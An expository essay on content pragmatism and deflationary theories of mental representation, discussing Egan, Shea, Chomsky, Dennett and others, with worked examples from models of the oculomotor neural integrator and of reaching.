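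Matthen uses the expectation of rolling to argue that content explains behaviour. People learn that spheres roll downhill. They do not learn this about everything that looks like a sphere, because they can tell real spheres from fakes by touch. So when someone in state C expects an object to roll, Matthen says, they do so because they took it to be a sphere. The correlation between C and spheres explains why this response usually succeeds, but he thinks we also need content to explain why the person responded this way at all.

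In a later published version of his criticisms, Matthen argued that nobody can understand how people control their movements without knowing about human joints, thumbs and evolutionary history. Egan (2013), in *Explaining representation*, replies that these facts help to explain why humans have the control system they do, which is a different question from how it works. She adds that even the question of why a system exists need not involve representation. Biologists can ask why some animals have compound eyes, for example, without asking what anything represents.

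She also replies, more generally, that Matthen expects unconscious states to have content because conscious experiences do. She accepts that seeing a ball is an experience *of* a ball. But computational theories are supposed to explain how such experiences are possible, so they cannot take content for granted.

This reply does not directly address the rolling ball, but Egan could answer that case too. Feeling a ball in the hand puts a person into some inner state, and experience links that state to an expectation of rolling. If C leads to the same state, the person will expect the thing they see to roll. The explanation groups C with certain effects of touch, and it can do so by their shared causal role.

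Matthen's example is still a problem for the view that standards of correctness come only from a theorist's gloss. A person who reaches for the supposed ball and feels a flat board will stop expecting it to roll. Touch has overridden vision, and would have done so without a scientist watching. Egan can describe this correction causally, as one state suppressing another. But a realist can point out that the causal description includes a difference between states the person keeps after checking and states they give up, which looks like the beginnings of a standard of correctness within the person.

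Egan also told Matthen that anyone who thinks content is essential to computational theories must show it by examining actual models. Heemskerk offers an example from research on face cells, and Michael Rescorla argues that Bayesian models of perception sort states by content.

### How Shea decides what a rat's brain cell represents

The philosopher Nicholas Shea tries to show that objective facts can do more to fix a state's content than Egan allows. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he defends a theory he calls *varitel semantics*. It is a form of teleosemantics, which bases content on a system's functions. Shea's version allows for several sources of function and several kinds of relation between inner states and the world.

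Shea begins with what he calls a *task function*, which is an outcome, such as getting food, that the system produces robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Something must also have stabilised the outcome. Natural selection may have favoured ancestors that produced it, the creature may have learned to produce it from feedback, or it may have helped the creature itself stay alive. For a machine, it is enough that someone designed it to produce the outcome.

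The system achieves such outcomes by exploiting relations between its inner states and the world. One is correlation, and Shea needs only a weak kind, in which a condition C is more likely given a state R than it is overall, or P(C | R) > P(C). The other is structural correspondence, the relation between a map and the ground. Each of a rat's "place cells" fires when the rat is in a particular part of its surroundings, and cells for neighbouring places tend to fire together. The rat uses this pattern to plan routes, so for Shea the joint firing of two cells represents that two places are close together.

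An inner state usually correlates with many things. Suppose a place cell fires when a rat is at location L in a maze. The floor at L has a black dot on it, and certain landmarks are visible from there at certain angles, so the cell's firing also correlates with the dot and the view. In the past the rat set off from L in a particular direction and found food, which reinforced both the behaviour and the processing behind it. Shea asks which of the correlated conditions helped to cause the reinforcement. That direction led to food because the rat was at L; the dot made no difference. A scientist could mention the dot in an explanation, but would have to add that the dot is at L. Shea calls the correlation with the dot *mediated* and the correlation with L *unmediated*, and he holds that the cell represents L.

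The same approach can give contents to states at earlier stages of processing. In one of Shea's examples, some states correlate with the colours of surfaces and others with small local movements. A creature's brain combines them into a state that correlates with the direction in which a whole object is moving, and the creature learns to use this state to reach for the object. Colour helps to explain how the later state came to correlate with the object's direction, though not why the reaching succeeded. On Shea's account, the earlier states represent the conditions that jointly make that direction likely, provided that the conditions combine in a way that parallels the brain's processing.

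Egan (2020) objects in *Content is pragmatic* that the difference between mediated and unmediated correlations lies in our explanations, not in the world. The frog's internal state correlates objectively with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects, and since these normally occur together, the frog exploits all three correlations equally. An explanation that mentions nutritious objects seems more direct only because Shea has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. Egan therefore thinks Shea has made a pragmatic choice by picking the content that gives the most transparent explanation.

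Shea replies that causes determine the content, and that the transparency of the explanation is a by-product. The frog survived because it swallowed a fly, and he says that no view counts the object's being black as a cause of the frog's survival. Similarly, an object's volume may correlate with its mass, but only its mass tips the scales. He admits that it may be indeterminate whether the relevant cause was the object's being a fly or its being a nutritious flying object. If causal relations in biology turned out to depend on our interests, content would be in no worse a position than the other properties that biologists study.

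Shea's claim about blackness is too strong. If the fly had been white, the frog might not have snapped at it and would have gone hungry, so the fly's colour was one of the causes of the meal. Shea needs a narrower test: whether, given that the frog snapped, changing the colour of what it caught would have changed the benefit. A different colour would not have changed it, but replacing the fly with a pellet would have. This test has a definite answer whoever applies it.

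Egan could still ask why this is the right test. Karen Neander, who also bases content on function, thinks that a toad's prey-catching cells represent a moving wormlike stimulus, because that is what they respond to. Both theories pick out real facts, Shea's about what makes the behaviour succeed and Neander's about what triggers it. Shea can therefore answer the charge that his theory leaves the theorist to choose a content case by case. He has more trouble showing that "what the state represents" refers to the facts he picks out rather than to Neander's.

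Egan also thinks the facts in Shea's theory would explain success just as well if nobody called them representation. Shea argues that anyone who describes only a creature's sensory stimuli and muscle movements will miss larger patterns. For example, a rat may approach food whether it sees it or smells it. Egan agrees, but says one can describe these patterns by citing the inner structure, the food it correlates with and the outcome it causes. Shea calls this a dispute over the label "representation", but Egan denies that it is merely verbal.

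Shea's better answer is that we can't tell from correlations which outcomes count as successes. A frog that snaps at flies robustly gets both food and a wet tongue, but getting food counts as the success because of the history of stabilisation. If Egan leaves this history out, she has to explain what else makes an outcome a success. If she puts it into the theory proper, she has a standard of success that does not come from a gloss, which brings her close to Shea's definition of accuracy.

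Relying on history has a drawback. Suppose a chance event produced an exact duplicate of the trained rat a moment ago. It would run the same route to the food by the same inner steps, although none of its states would have acquired a content from learning or evolution. Shea's theory lets the duplicate acquire contents fairly soon, once it has begun to learn or to keep itself alive, but its first run would be as successful as the original rat's without them. This suggests that content, as Shea understands it, explains why the original rat has its abilities more than it explains how the rat gets to the food on a given day.

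### Choosing vehicles and choosing contents

Mace and Roskies doubt that Egan can remain a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about content, because researchers find vehicles partly by attributing content. They expect her view to become either pragmatism or realism about both. They grant that someone might eventually describe in purely causal terms what a piece of brain tissue does, but they think a philosopher who considered only that description would miss much of the science.

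Egan replies that the features researchers vary or measure help determine a state's content but are not themselves its content. This reply leaves open how researchers can identify the vehicle. Suppose a cell fires ten times in a tenth of a second. The vehicle might be the number of spikes or their timing. An experimenter could stimulate the cell artificially, keep the number at ten and vary the timing. If the cells that receive the signal respond the same way each time, the timing is not part of the vehicle for them. This experiment tests whether the timing has a causal role, and its result does not depend on what anyone thinks the spikes represent.

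Some of the receiving cells may respond to the number of spikes and others to the timing. Researchers would then study whichever pattern mattered for the ability that interested them. Both patterns would still be real, so Egan can accept that researchers' purposes guide the choice of vehicle and remain a realist about vehicles. But a realist about content can reason the same way. Perhaps the frog's state really represents flies, food and small dark things, and biologists mention only the content that concerns them.

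Egan's best response would be that the contents conflict but the vehicles do not. One burst of spikes can have both a number and a timing. But if someone flicks a black pellet past the frog, the frog's state is accurate if it means "small dark moving thing" and mistaken if it means "food". A realist who accepts all the contents has to say that the same state is right relative to some and wrong relative to others. This position is consistent, but it lacks the single standard of correctness that most realists want.

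Egan also denies that she invented the intentional gloss to avoid explaining where content comes from. She argues that scientists in general use informal glosses to make their theories easier to follow and to connect them with everyday questions. Astronomers, for example, explain day and night by the Earth's rotation, but an almanac still lists when the Sun will "rise", because that is what people want to know.

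She adds that theorists want their theories to hold everywhere, including places like Twin Earth, where a gloss written for Earth would not apply.

This argument needs more than the fact that content is local, because Egan includes the ecological component in the theory proper, and that component is local too. Her 1999 article suggests a better reason for leaving content out. To understand how a leaf falls in a storm, physicists describe the leaf and the wind separately, then work out how they interact. Egan wants theorists of the mind to separate the mechanism from its surroundings in the same way. Saying that a state represents an edge mixes the two, because whether it does depends on both the filter and the behaviour of light.

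That is a good reason to keep content out of the description of the mechanism, but a weaker reason to keep it out of the whole theory, which must also explain what happens when the mechanism and its surroundings interact. Physicists do not treat the leaf's path as a gloss, even though it depends on both the leaf and the wind.

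## Other ways to be deflationary about mental content

Several other philosophers doubt that a special relation connects brain states with what they are about. William Ramsey, who defends realism in *Defending Representation Realism* (2021), notes that these doubts take different forms. Some deflationists think a theory can be explanatory even if no real structure in the brain plays a representational role. Others deny only that content is objective, and Egan is in this second group because she is a realist about vehicles. The views also differ over what, if anything, makes it correct to say that a brain state represents an edge.

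### Chomsky: representation without the "of"

Nelson Goodman pointed out in the 1960s that a picture of a unicorn can't be related to a unicorn, because there are no unicorns. "Unicorn picture" must therefore name a kind of picture, much as "miniature" does. Egan traces Chomsky's view back to this idea. Chomsky takes a vision scientist's phrase "representation of a cube" to name a kind of inner structure, which scientists identify by its role in processing.

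He points out that the same structure can arise from a real rotating cube, from brief flashes on a screen, or from imagination. He sees no further question about what the structure represents. He treats the phonetic and semantic representations of linguistics in the same way. Other systems in the mind use them in speech and interpretation, and "there is no reason to seek any other relation to the world".

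Cummins pictures an adder as a bridge, with physical states along the lower span, numbers along the upper span, and an interpretation connecting them. Chomsky, as Egan puts it, lops off the top span. Egan objects that too many things would then count as representations. Psychologists often define a representation as a state that carries information and mediates between what happens to an intelligent system and what the system does. Without the requirement that it carry information, hunger and tiredness would count as representations.

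Chomsky could reply that he means only structures of a certain sort, such as those that grammatical rules build and rearrange. This would rule out tiredness, but "representation" would then mean no more than "structure of that sort". He might accept that, since he wrote in a 2003 reply to Egan that he knew of no notion of representational content clear enough to use in explaining how inner computational systems enter into an organism's life.

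Egan's other objection is that Chomsky loses the connection between the mechanism and the competence it was supposed to explain. Linguists want to explain a competence, such as understanding speech, which people can exercise well or badly, but Chomsky wants to keep talk of mistakes and of solving problems out of science because he thinks it reflects parochial human interests. Egan argues that describing a structure as representing a noun phrase restores the connection.

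Egan can't press this very far, though, because on her own view the theory proper is enough to explain the capacity without any gloss. If Chomsky accepted her ecological component, his explanation would be complete by her standards and only harder to follow. They would then disagree only about what people may reasonably ask of science. Egan grants that it may be parochial to want to see inner processes as the exercise of an ability, but she sees no reason for scientists to ignore that interest. Biology depends on a similar interest, since the line between living and non-living matter is as arbitrary for fundamental physics as the line between reasoning and making a mistake.

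### How a gloss differs from a fiction

Fictionalists about mental content think that scientists' talk of representation is like talk about Sherlock Holmes. It is correct to say that Holmes lives in Baker Street and incorrect to say that he lives in Brixton, although he doesn't exist. Similarly, on their view, "This cell represents an edge" is literally false, but it is the right thing to say within a useful story.

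Mark Sprevak set out this view in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations* (2013), but he did not endorse it. He objected that fictionalists still have to explain representation, and that they can't account for its role in scientific explanations.

In slides for a 2018 talk, Egan rejects fictionalism as a general account. One motive for fictionalism is the idea that the brain is only metaphorically a computer. She replies that a metaphor would not explain an ability, and that brains compute functions as literally as pocket calculators do. On her view, a fully developed theory describes real structures, and the contents scientists assign to them are a gloss on those structures. She accepts fictionalism only for the early stages of research, before anyone has specified the structures.

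Her examples of glosses include Niels Bohr's description of the atom as a planetary system. Orlandi uses almost the same example, of particles as tiny planets, to illustrate *fictionalism*. Realism about the underlying thing therefore can't be the whole difference between the gloss view and fictionalism, because a fictionalist can agree that the brain structures exist, just as everyone agrees that atoms do, and say that only their contents are made up.

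The views differ more clearly over whether the attribution is true. A fictionalist holds that "EDGE represents edges" is strictly false, as is any claim that the structure was accurate or mistaken, while Egan holds that these claims can be true relative to a gloss. Similarly, a shop may be on the left for someone walking north and on the right for someone walking south. Neither person is pretending, even though the shop has no left-or-right position of its own.

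Facts constrain a gloss, but that is not enough to distinguish it from a fiction, because the author of a historical novel also has to respect some facts.

### What makes an attribution correct?

Cummins answers that an attribution is correct if there is a mapping under which the system does what the attribution requires. He applies this to much more than adding machines. Galileo used diagrams to work out how far a uniformly accelerating body travels. If the body goes from rest to 10 metres per second in 4 seconds, the diagram is a right-angled triangle with perpendicular sides of 4 and 10. Its area is ½ × 4 × 10 = 20, and the body travels 20 metres. One side represents time and the area represents distance because, read this way, the geometry gives the right answers.

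Whether a mapping works does not depend on what anyone wants, so attributions can be straightforwardly true. But the same triangle also represents the earnings of someone whose hourly pay rises steadily from nothing to £10 over four hours, for a total of £20. As Egan says, mappings are easy to find, which is why the received view requires a stronger relation.

Cummins later tried to allow for error by separating what a representation means from its target, the thing it is supposed to be applied to. In *Why I’m Not a Content Pragmatist* and the discussion that followed it, Neander suspects that Cummins is still a pragmatist without saying so. Cummins's targets depend on functions, and he thinks what counts as a function depends partly on what someone is trying to explain.

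Daniel Dennett looks at the behaviour of a whole agent instead of its inner states. To predict what a chess computer will do, one can ignore the electronics and assume that it wants to win and knows that its queen is under attack. Dennett calls this taking the *intentional stance*. On his view, it is correct to attribute a belief to an agent if the belief belongs to a scheme of beliefs and desires that reliably predicts the agent's behaviour.

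In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argues that such attributions pick out something real. Roughly, a pattern is present in data, whether or not anyone notices it, if one can describe the data more briefly than by listing them. Suppose 10,000 binary digits alternate between 0 and 1 except for 100 errors. One can describe them by giving the rule and the positions of the errors. Each position takes 14 binary digits, so the description needs about 1,400 digits instead of 10,000.

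Two people might describe the same data differently, one accepting more errors for a simpler rule. Dennett allows that two schemes of belief could fit someone's behaviour about equally well, with no deeper fact about which is correct. He also does not require a separate inner structure for each belief, so his view is awkward to apply to Marr's filter, where scientists want to know about one particular structure rather than a whole person's behaviour.

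Dimitri Coelho Mollo has defended two views closer to Egan's. In *Content Pragmatism Defended*, Coelho Mollo (2017) argues that content pragmatism is coherent, though he does not claim that it is true. On this view, attributing content to a system's state is appropriate if it helps theorists explain or understand what the system does, and there is no further fact about what the state represents. He would drop Egan's mathematical content, which he thinks needlessly complicates the view.

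Coelho Mollo also agrees with Ramsey that cases like Visua and Twin Visua do not refute realism. He thinks pragmatists need the bolder claim that scientists have good reason to assign different contents to the same states in the same creature and the same environment. He calls this largely an empirical question, and suggests that the claim fits theories on which the brain reuses its parts for many tasks.

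Using the same cells for several tasks may not be enough to support a pragmatist view of content. The toad's prey-catching cells help it both to recognise a wormlike stimulus and to locate it. Neander points out that these two contents are compatible. A single state can represent something wormlike at a certain place, and it can represent what is there correctly but misrepresent where it is. Extra tasks make the content more complicated, but a pragmatist needs contents that conflict over whether the toad has made a particular mistake.

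In *Deflationary Realism*, Coelho Mollo (2020) moves closer to realism. He argues that scientists take a model people already understand, that of public representations such as maps and sentences, and extend it to brains. He thinks a shared explanatory target justifies the extension. For example, a walker's map and a rat's place cells might both help to explain navigation. The model is idealised and fits the brain only partly, so an attribution is correct to the extent that it fits. According to Neander, Egan has also suggested treating content ascriptions as idealisations.

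Philosophers disagree about whether idealisation helps the realist. Kirchhoff, introducing *The Idealized Mind* (2025), argues that models of the mind use idealised terms that have no counterpart in reality. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* defends the opposite conclusion, that an imperfect model can still capture central features of cognition to a very good approximation. Physicists sometimes treat the molecules of a gas as points without size. Real molecules have size, but the model still describes something that exists, whereas nothing corresponded to caloric, the fluid once supposed to be heat. A deflationary realist needs to say which real feature of the brain an idealised content approximates. If the answer is a correlation or a match in structure, the view becomes hard to tell apart from ordinary realism.

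The table compares these views on cognitive content, with realism included for contrast.

| View | Are vehicles real? | Can attributions be true? | What makes them so? | Does the theory need them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content realism | Yes | Yes | A relation that holds whatever anyone's interests | Yes |
| Chomsky | Yes, as inner structures | Only as names for kinds of structure | The structure's role in processing | No |
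| Fictionalism | Versions differ | Only within the fiction | The rules of the story | Only as a useful story |
| Cummins | Yes | Yes, but many at once | A mapping that fits what the system does | Yes |
| Dennett | Beliefs need no separate vehicles | Yes, within limits | Success in predicting behaviour | Yes, for predicting whole agents |
| Content pragmatism (Coelho Mollo) | Yes | Only relative to a purpose | Usefulness to theorists | Only in a gloss |
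| Deflationary realism | Yes | Approximately | Partial fit between model and brain | Yes, in an idealised model |
| Egan's deflationism | Yes | Only relative to a gloss | Facts about the system together with theorists' purposes | Only in a gloss |

### Does content pragmatism collapse?

Neander doubts that content pragmatism is a separate position. She recognises three views of aboutness. Dualists say it is a basic feature of the world, eliminativists say it doesn't exist, and naturalists say it arises from facts that do not involve meaning. She argues that a pragmatist who says enough to make her position clear will end up holding one of these views.

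Eliminativism threatens pragmatism if scientists will eventually be able to do without content, because the two views would then differ only about when to give it up. Egan replied in the online discussion of Neander's paper that content will remain essential as long as people see themselves as rational creatures who solve problems and sometimes make mistakes. Coelho Mollo goes further and says that no scientific progress will remove the need for content, because the capacities that scientists want to explain involve a creature's success in dealing with its surroundings.

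Egan's conditional version is safer. A future scientist could describe reaching as a hand closing on a cup, and might lose interest in other descriptions. But if people keep asking how anyone sees what is where, someone will have to connect the mechanism to that question. This is enough to distinguish the pragmatist from an eliminativist who wants scientists to stop talking about content.

Neander asks how attributions of content could remain useful forever if they did not capture something real. Coelho Mollo answers that decades of attempts to find a naturalistic basis for content have had little success, while accounts of physical computation look more promising. He thinks this justifies keeping content out of the theory for now, but he admits that the argument would be much weaker if someone found such a basis. Content pragmatism is therefore reasonable but not settled.

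Egan answers more directly that the correlation between EDGE and edges is real and is enough to explain why attributing content to EDGE is useful.

Neander also argues against the idea that different purposes call for different contents. Biologists may call what the toad eats "prey" when they explain the toad's place in its habitat, but Neander observes that only the biologists need the concept of prey for that, so it doesn't follow that the toad represents anything as prey. This is a good objection to Egan's frog example, in which only one of the three purposes concerns how the frog sees. Egan's stronger cases come from within the study of vision, such as the choice between describing a zero-crossing as a discontinuity in the image and as an edge in the scene.

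Even if two methods for explaining vision did support rival contents, Neander says, a naturalist could accept both. The state would really have one content relative to one method and another relative to the other. Egan could agree with much of this, but her pragmatism would still differ from Neander's kind of naturalism, because she would deny that the state had either content apart from anyone's purposes. If a frog snapped at a drifting seed long before there were any biologists, a realist such as Neander would think there was already a fact about whether it had misrepresented the seed. For Egan, people can now describe the frog as having made a mistake, but nothing in the frog or its surroundings settled whether it had.

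A commenter proposed that one vehicle might have several contents relative to different scientific perspectives. Neander conceded that her arguments did not rule this out, but she suspected that it was false, because a thought about a rabbit is about a rabbit and not about undetached rabbit parts, and the contents that scientists ascribe should eventually match the contents of people's thoughts. She allowed that content might still be indeterminate at lower levels of processing, which is where Egan's best examples are.

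Dualism is the hardest of the three to avoid. A shopping list is about milk because of what its writer meant, so its aboutness is *derived*. *Original* intentionality does not come from any other aboutness in this way. If a frog's state is about flies only because of what biologists are trying to explain, its content is derived from theirs. But a biologist's aim of explaining frogs is itself about frogs. Neander argues that pragmatists have either left this aboutness unexplained or made it basic. (Coelho Mollo prefers to call the second option primitivism, since someone could treat content as a basic scientific posit without believing in anything immaterial.)

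In 2015, Egan answered that her account covered only the contents cognitive scientists ascribe to inner states, and that it was not a metaphysical theory of representation. Neander replied that in that case content pragmatism was not a rival to the three positions, and that she was no longer sure how far she and Egan disagreed. Coelho Mollo suggests that pragmatists could use a different theory, perhaps Dennett's, for people's beliefs and aims.

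Egan can no longer easily keep the two apart, because her 2025 book treats beliefs in the same way. As Orlandi explains, Egan thinks that saying what someone believes picks out a complex of causes in them, to predict and explain their behaviour. A biologist's aim would then have its content relative to a further gloss, which someone gives for their own purpose, and so on.

This regress does not force Egan into dualism, because she never needs a basic, unexplained aboutness. The biologist writes "fly" instead of "food" because of some inner state with the right causes and effects, and that state can have those effects before anyone describes it as an aim. Content pragmatism therefore seems stable as an account of what belongs in a scientific theory of the mind, but it does not yet offer a fourth answer to Neander's question about where aboutness comes from.

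To answer that question, Egan would also have to say how the words in a gloss get their meanings. The biologist attributes content to the frog only if her word "fly" means *fly*. If words get their meanings from what speakers believe and intend, and those beliefs and intentions have contents only relative to further glosses, the explanation is circular. Egan might avoid this by explaining the meanings of words by how a community uses and corrects them, if she could describe those practices without assuming that anyone's beliefs already had content. Deflationary realists have a similar problem, because they start from public representations such as maps and sentences.

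## How the brain holds the eyes still and guides the hand

Besides Marr's filter, Egan uses two models of movement to show how mathematics explains an ability. One describes how the eyes stay still after a glance, and the other describes how a hand reaches an object. In both cases success is a physical result, which fits her claim that a theory can do without cognitive content. But Oron Shagrir argued in *Structural representations and the brain* (2012) that the work on eyes posits inner states that share a structure with what they represent, as maps do.

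### Keeping a running total of velocity

When someone glances from a book to a clock, cells in the brainstem fire in a burst that lasts a fraction of a second and closely follows the velocity of the eyes. The tissue around each eye pulls it back towards the centre, so the muscles have to keep pulling for as long as the person looks at the clock. The motor neurons that drive those muscles therefore need a signal that continues after the burst ends and depends on where the eyes point.

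David Robinson, in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, explains why this signal is unusually easy to study. Opposing eye muscles never contract together and the eyes never lift a load, so one equation can relate a motor neuron's firing to the position and velocity of the eye. A simple version, with invented numbers, is

firing rate = 100 + 4 × position + 0.5 × velocity,

where position is in degrees from the centre and the rate is in spikes per second. A neuron that obeyed this equation would fire 140 times a second while the eye rested at 10 degrees.

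The burst supplies the velocity term, but the position term has to come from somewhere else. Position is the *integral* of velocity, which means that one can find it by keeping a running total of the distance covered. For a glance of 10 degrees, the total might build up like this:

| Time (seconds) | Velocity (degrees per second) | Distance covered (degrees) | Position at the end (degrees) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
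| 0.00–0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01–0.02 | 300 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.02–0.03 | 400 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.03–0.04 | 200 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.04–0.05 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the last row the velocity is back to 0 and the position is still 10. Neuroscientists use the term *neural integrator* for a circuit that turns the velocity signal into a position signal this way.

It is hard to build one out of nerve cells, because a cell's activity dies away soon after its input stops. Suppose that the activity x of a cell fades with a time constant T, so that it falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value in T seconds. Suppose also that the cell's neighbours feed a fraction w of its activity back to it, and that it receives an input u. Then

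T dx/dt = −x + wx + u = −(1 − w)x + u.

Once the input stops, u is 0, and the activity is

x(t) = x(0)e^(−t/τ), where τ = T/(1 − w).

The feedback stretches the time constant from T to T/(1 − w). If w is exactly 1, the leak disappears and the equation becomes T dx/dt = u, so x is the running total of the input, divided by T. The table shows what would happen to an eye that started at 10 degrees and followed this signal if T were 0.1 seconds. These values are also illustrative.

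| Feedback w | Effective time constant | Position after one second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 seconds | almost 0 degrees |
| 0.9 | 1 second | 3.7 degrees |
| 0.995 | 20 seconds | 9.5 degrees |
| 1 | no decay | 10 degrees |
| 1.005 | none, because the activity grows | 10.5 degrees |

Okamura, Baker and Hirata (2011), in *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator*, call an integrator "leaky" if its signal decays and "unstable" if its signal keeps growing. Human integrators leak only slightly. According to Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, people can hold their eyes still in complete darkness for up to dozens of seconds, with a slow drift that is usually less than one degree per second. In the model, an eye at 10 degrees starts to drift back at 10/τ degrees per second, so the time constant τ must exceed 10 seconds to keep the drift below one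 degree per second. The eye would drift at 0.5 degrees per second with w = 0.995 and at 10 degrees per second with w = 0.9.

So the feedback has to be precise. Slow connections between cells make this easier. *The performance of mind* (2026) reports that NMDA receptors lengthen the currents at the integrator's synapses a hundredfold. If T were 0.001 seconds instead of 0.1, a time constant of 20 seconds would require w to be 0.99995, and the margin for error would be a hundred times smaller.

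### Many cells and one line of resting states

A real integrator contains many cells, and no single cell stores the position of the eyes. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, proposed that the network's persistent patterns of activity form a *line attractor*, a line of resting states to which the network returns after a disturbance.

Two groups of cells are enough to show the idea. Suppose one group is more active when the eyes point right, and the other when they point left. Each group excites itself with a strength of 0.6 and inhibits the other with a strength of 0.4. If the right group's activity rises by 10 and the left group's falls by 10, the right group's input rises by 0.6 × 10 because it excites itself more, and by another 0.4 × 10 because the left group inhibits it less. The feedback on the *difference* between the groups is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the difference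 persists. If the activity of both groups rises by the same amount, the feedback is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and with T = 0.1 seconds the disturbance fades with a time constant of 0.125 seconds.

On a graph with one axis for each group's activity, the network's state quickly returns to a line where total activity is normal. It can rest anywhere along that line, and each point corresponds to a different eye position. The network model in *Fixational drift is driven by diffusive dynamics in central neural circuitry* (2022) has this general structure, with spiking neurons and parameter values suited to the monkey.

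### Finding the integrator in the brain

Robinson inferred the integrator's existence before anyone had found it. As Shagrir recounts, Robinson pointed out in 1968 that some cells in the vestibular nuclei of the brainstem fire in proportion to the velocity of the head, while motor neurons further along fire in proportion to the position of the eye, so something in between had to integrate velocity into position. *The performance of mind* puts the discovery of the circuit about two decades later. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the part that controls horizontal movement seems to lie in two small regions of the brainstem. When damage stops it from working, the eyes drift back to a resting position after every glance.

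*Eye position and eye velocity integrators reside in separate brainstem nuclei* describes recordings from single neurons in goldfish that distinguished two adjacent integrators. One turns velocity commands into the position signal that holds the eye in place. The other stores the relative velocity of the head and the visual surroundings, and steadies the gaze while the fish or its surroundings keep moving. When the researchers temporarily inactivated each integrator with the anaesthetic lidocaine, the fish had the problems expected if the two did separate jobs.

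The mechanism of the feedback was harder to establish. *Different roles for ipsilateral positive feedback and commissural inhibitory networks* (Inagaki and Hirata, 2015) names two candidates, excitation among cells on the same side of the brain and inhibition between the two sides. The model with two groups uses both. Silencing one group in that model would leave the other with a feedback of only 0.6, and its activity would fade with a time constant of a quarter of a second, wherever the eyes pointed.

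Aksay, Olasagasti and colleagues (2007), in *Functional dissection of circuitry in a neural integrator*, tried this in goldfish. They used drugs to silence one population of cells and measured the eye's position and the other population's firing. The firing drifted in only half of the eye's range. They concluded that each population sustains its own activity and that the inhibition coordinates the two populations rather than sustaining the signal.

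Even the line attractor may be an idealization. *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (2014) reports that, in zebrafish, pulses of light that either excited or silenced the integrator's cells could shift the eyes towards the centre. Noise also made the best-fitting model drift steadily towards the centre, whereas in earlier models it pushed the eyes at random in either direction. With enough noise, the model behaves more like a network with one resting state than like one with a line of them.

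These experiments changed the account of the wiring, and perhaps of the line, but researchers went on describing the circuit as an integrator, which gives Egan some support. A description of the function can remain useful while scientists revise their ideas about the algorithm and the cells, and it gives them something to look for. Robinson himself warned that diagrams with boxes such as "integrator" don't help much to predict what a single neuron will do.

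### From a hand to a cup in three computations

Egan's other example comes from a 2005 book by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise on the computations behind reaching and pointing. A person sits at a table looking straight ahead and reaches for a cup. As Egan describes it, their model divides the problem into three computations.

The brain first has to work out where the hand is. It uses signals from the muscles of the arm, neck and eyes, together with the angles of the joints, to compute the hand's position in visual coordinates, which are centred on the eyes. This computation, called *forward kinematics*, matches how the hand feels with how it looks. The brain also locates the cup, using the retinal image and the orientation of the eyes and head.

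Next it subtracts. Suppose that the hand is at (10, 5) and the cup is at (30, 20), in centimetres across and away from the person. Then

(30, 20) − (10, 5) = (20, 15).

This *difference vector* means the hand has to move 20 centimetres to the right and 15 forward, or 25 in a straight line. The brain keeps checking both positions until the difference is zero. If the eyes move during the reach, it has to update both positions. For example, a shift that changes the hand's position to (5, 5) changes the cup's to (25, 20), so the difference is still (20, 15). If the brain updated only the cup's position, the difference would be (15, 15) and the hand would stop five centimetres to the left of the cup.

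Finally, the brain has to turn the difference vector into changes of joint angle and commands for muscle force, a step called *inverse kinematics and dynamics*. The angle change depends on the arm's posture as well as the difference vector, so Egan is simplifying when she writes it as a function of the vector alone. For example, if an arm with two 30-centimetre segments is stretched out to the right, the hand is at (60, 0) from the shoulder. To move the hand by (−30, 30), the person can keep the shoulder where it is and bend the elbow by 90 degrees. To move it by (−30, 30) again, they have to turn the shoulder by 90 degrees and straighten the elbow.

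The same arm shows why the brain's choice of planning coordinates matters. In the first of those movements, turning only the elbow would carry the hand along an arc. For the hand to follow a straight line, the shoulder would have to swing back by just over 20 degrees and then return. Egan notes that people's hands usually do take a straight path, at a smoothly changing speed, although infinitely many other paths lead to the cup. We would expect this if the brain plans the movement in visual space and the joint angles follow from that plan.

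Egan compares the subtraction to navigation. A mariner who knows the distance and bearing from his home port to his ship, and from the port to buried treasure, can subtract the first vector from the second to plot a course to the treasure. If the ship is 10 miles east and 5 north of the port, and the treasure is 30 east and 20 north, he has to sail 20 miles east and 15 north. The arithmetic is the same as in the reach. For Egan, calling the mechanism a vector subtractor places it in a class of devices that people already understand.

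### How good is the evidence for subtraction?

Shadmehr and Wise assign the three computations to networks in the posterior parietal, premotor and primary motor cortex respectively. Experiments on monkeys had already found cells in the posterior parietal cortex that carry some of the information the model requires. Shagrir reports that 15 per cent of the cells sampled responded only to eye position, 21 per cent responded to a target's position on the retina regardless of eye position, and 57 per cent combined the two.

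In 1988 David Zipser and Richard Andersen trained an artificial network to work out a target's position relative to the head from inputs like those of the first two groups. The units in the middle of the trained network resembled the cells that combine both kinds of information. These cells multiply the two signals, so one might fire 10 times a second for a target at the spot on the retina where it responds most when the eyes point left, and 30 times for the same spot when they point right. The network's output units gave the target's position relative to the head directly, but researchers had not found cells like them in that part of the brain.

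So there is good evidence that the brain combines the right inputs, but less evidence that it subtracts them as a separate step. Later research on the arm, the head and locomotion suggests that the brain has separate controllers for moving and for holding still. The difference vector alone would not explain holding still, because it is zero once the hand has reached the cup, but the muscles still have to support the arm.

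The disagreement about eye movements is more basic, because some researchers deny that the brain reduces a difference between encoded positions at all. They describe a steady gaze as a balance between opposing commands, and a movement as the return to balance after a disturbance. They point out that disrupting areas that supposedly encode where to look also changes how fast the eyes move. If a similar account were correct for reaching, Egan's general view could survive, but she would have named the wrong function in her example. The integrator is the better test of her view because researchers have recorded its inputs and outputs and have also disrupted it.

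### Why integrating helps

Desert ants find their way back to the nest by keeping track of their own movements, which also requires integration. Egan sorts mechanisms by the mathematical function they compute, so an ant circuit that computed the same integral as the human eye-control circuit would be the same kind of computational mechanism.

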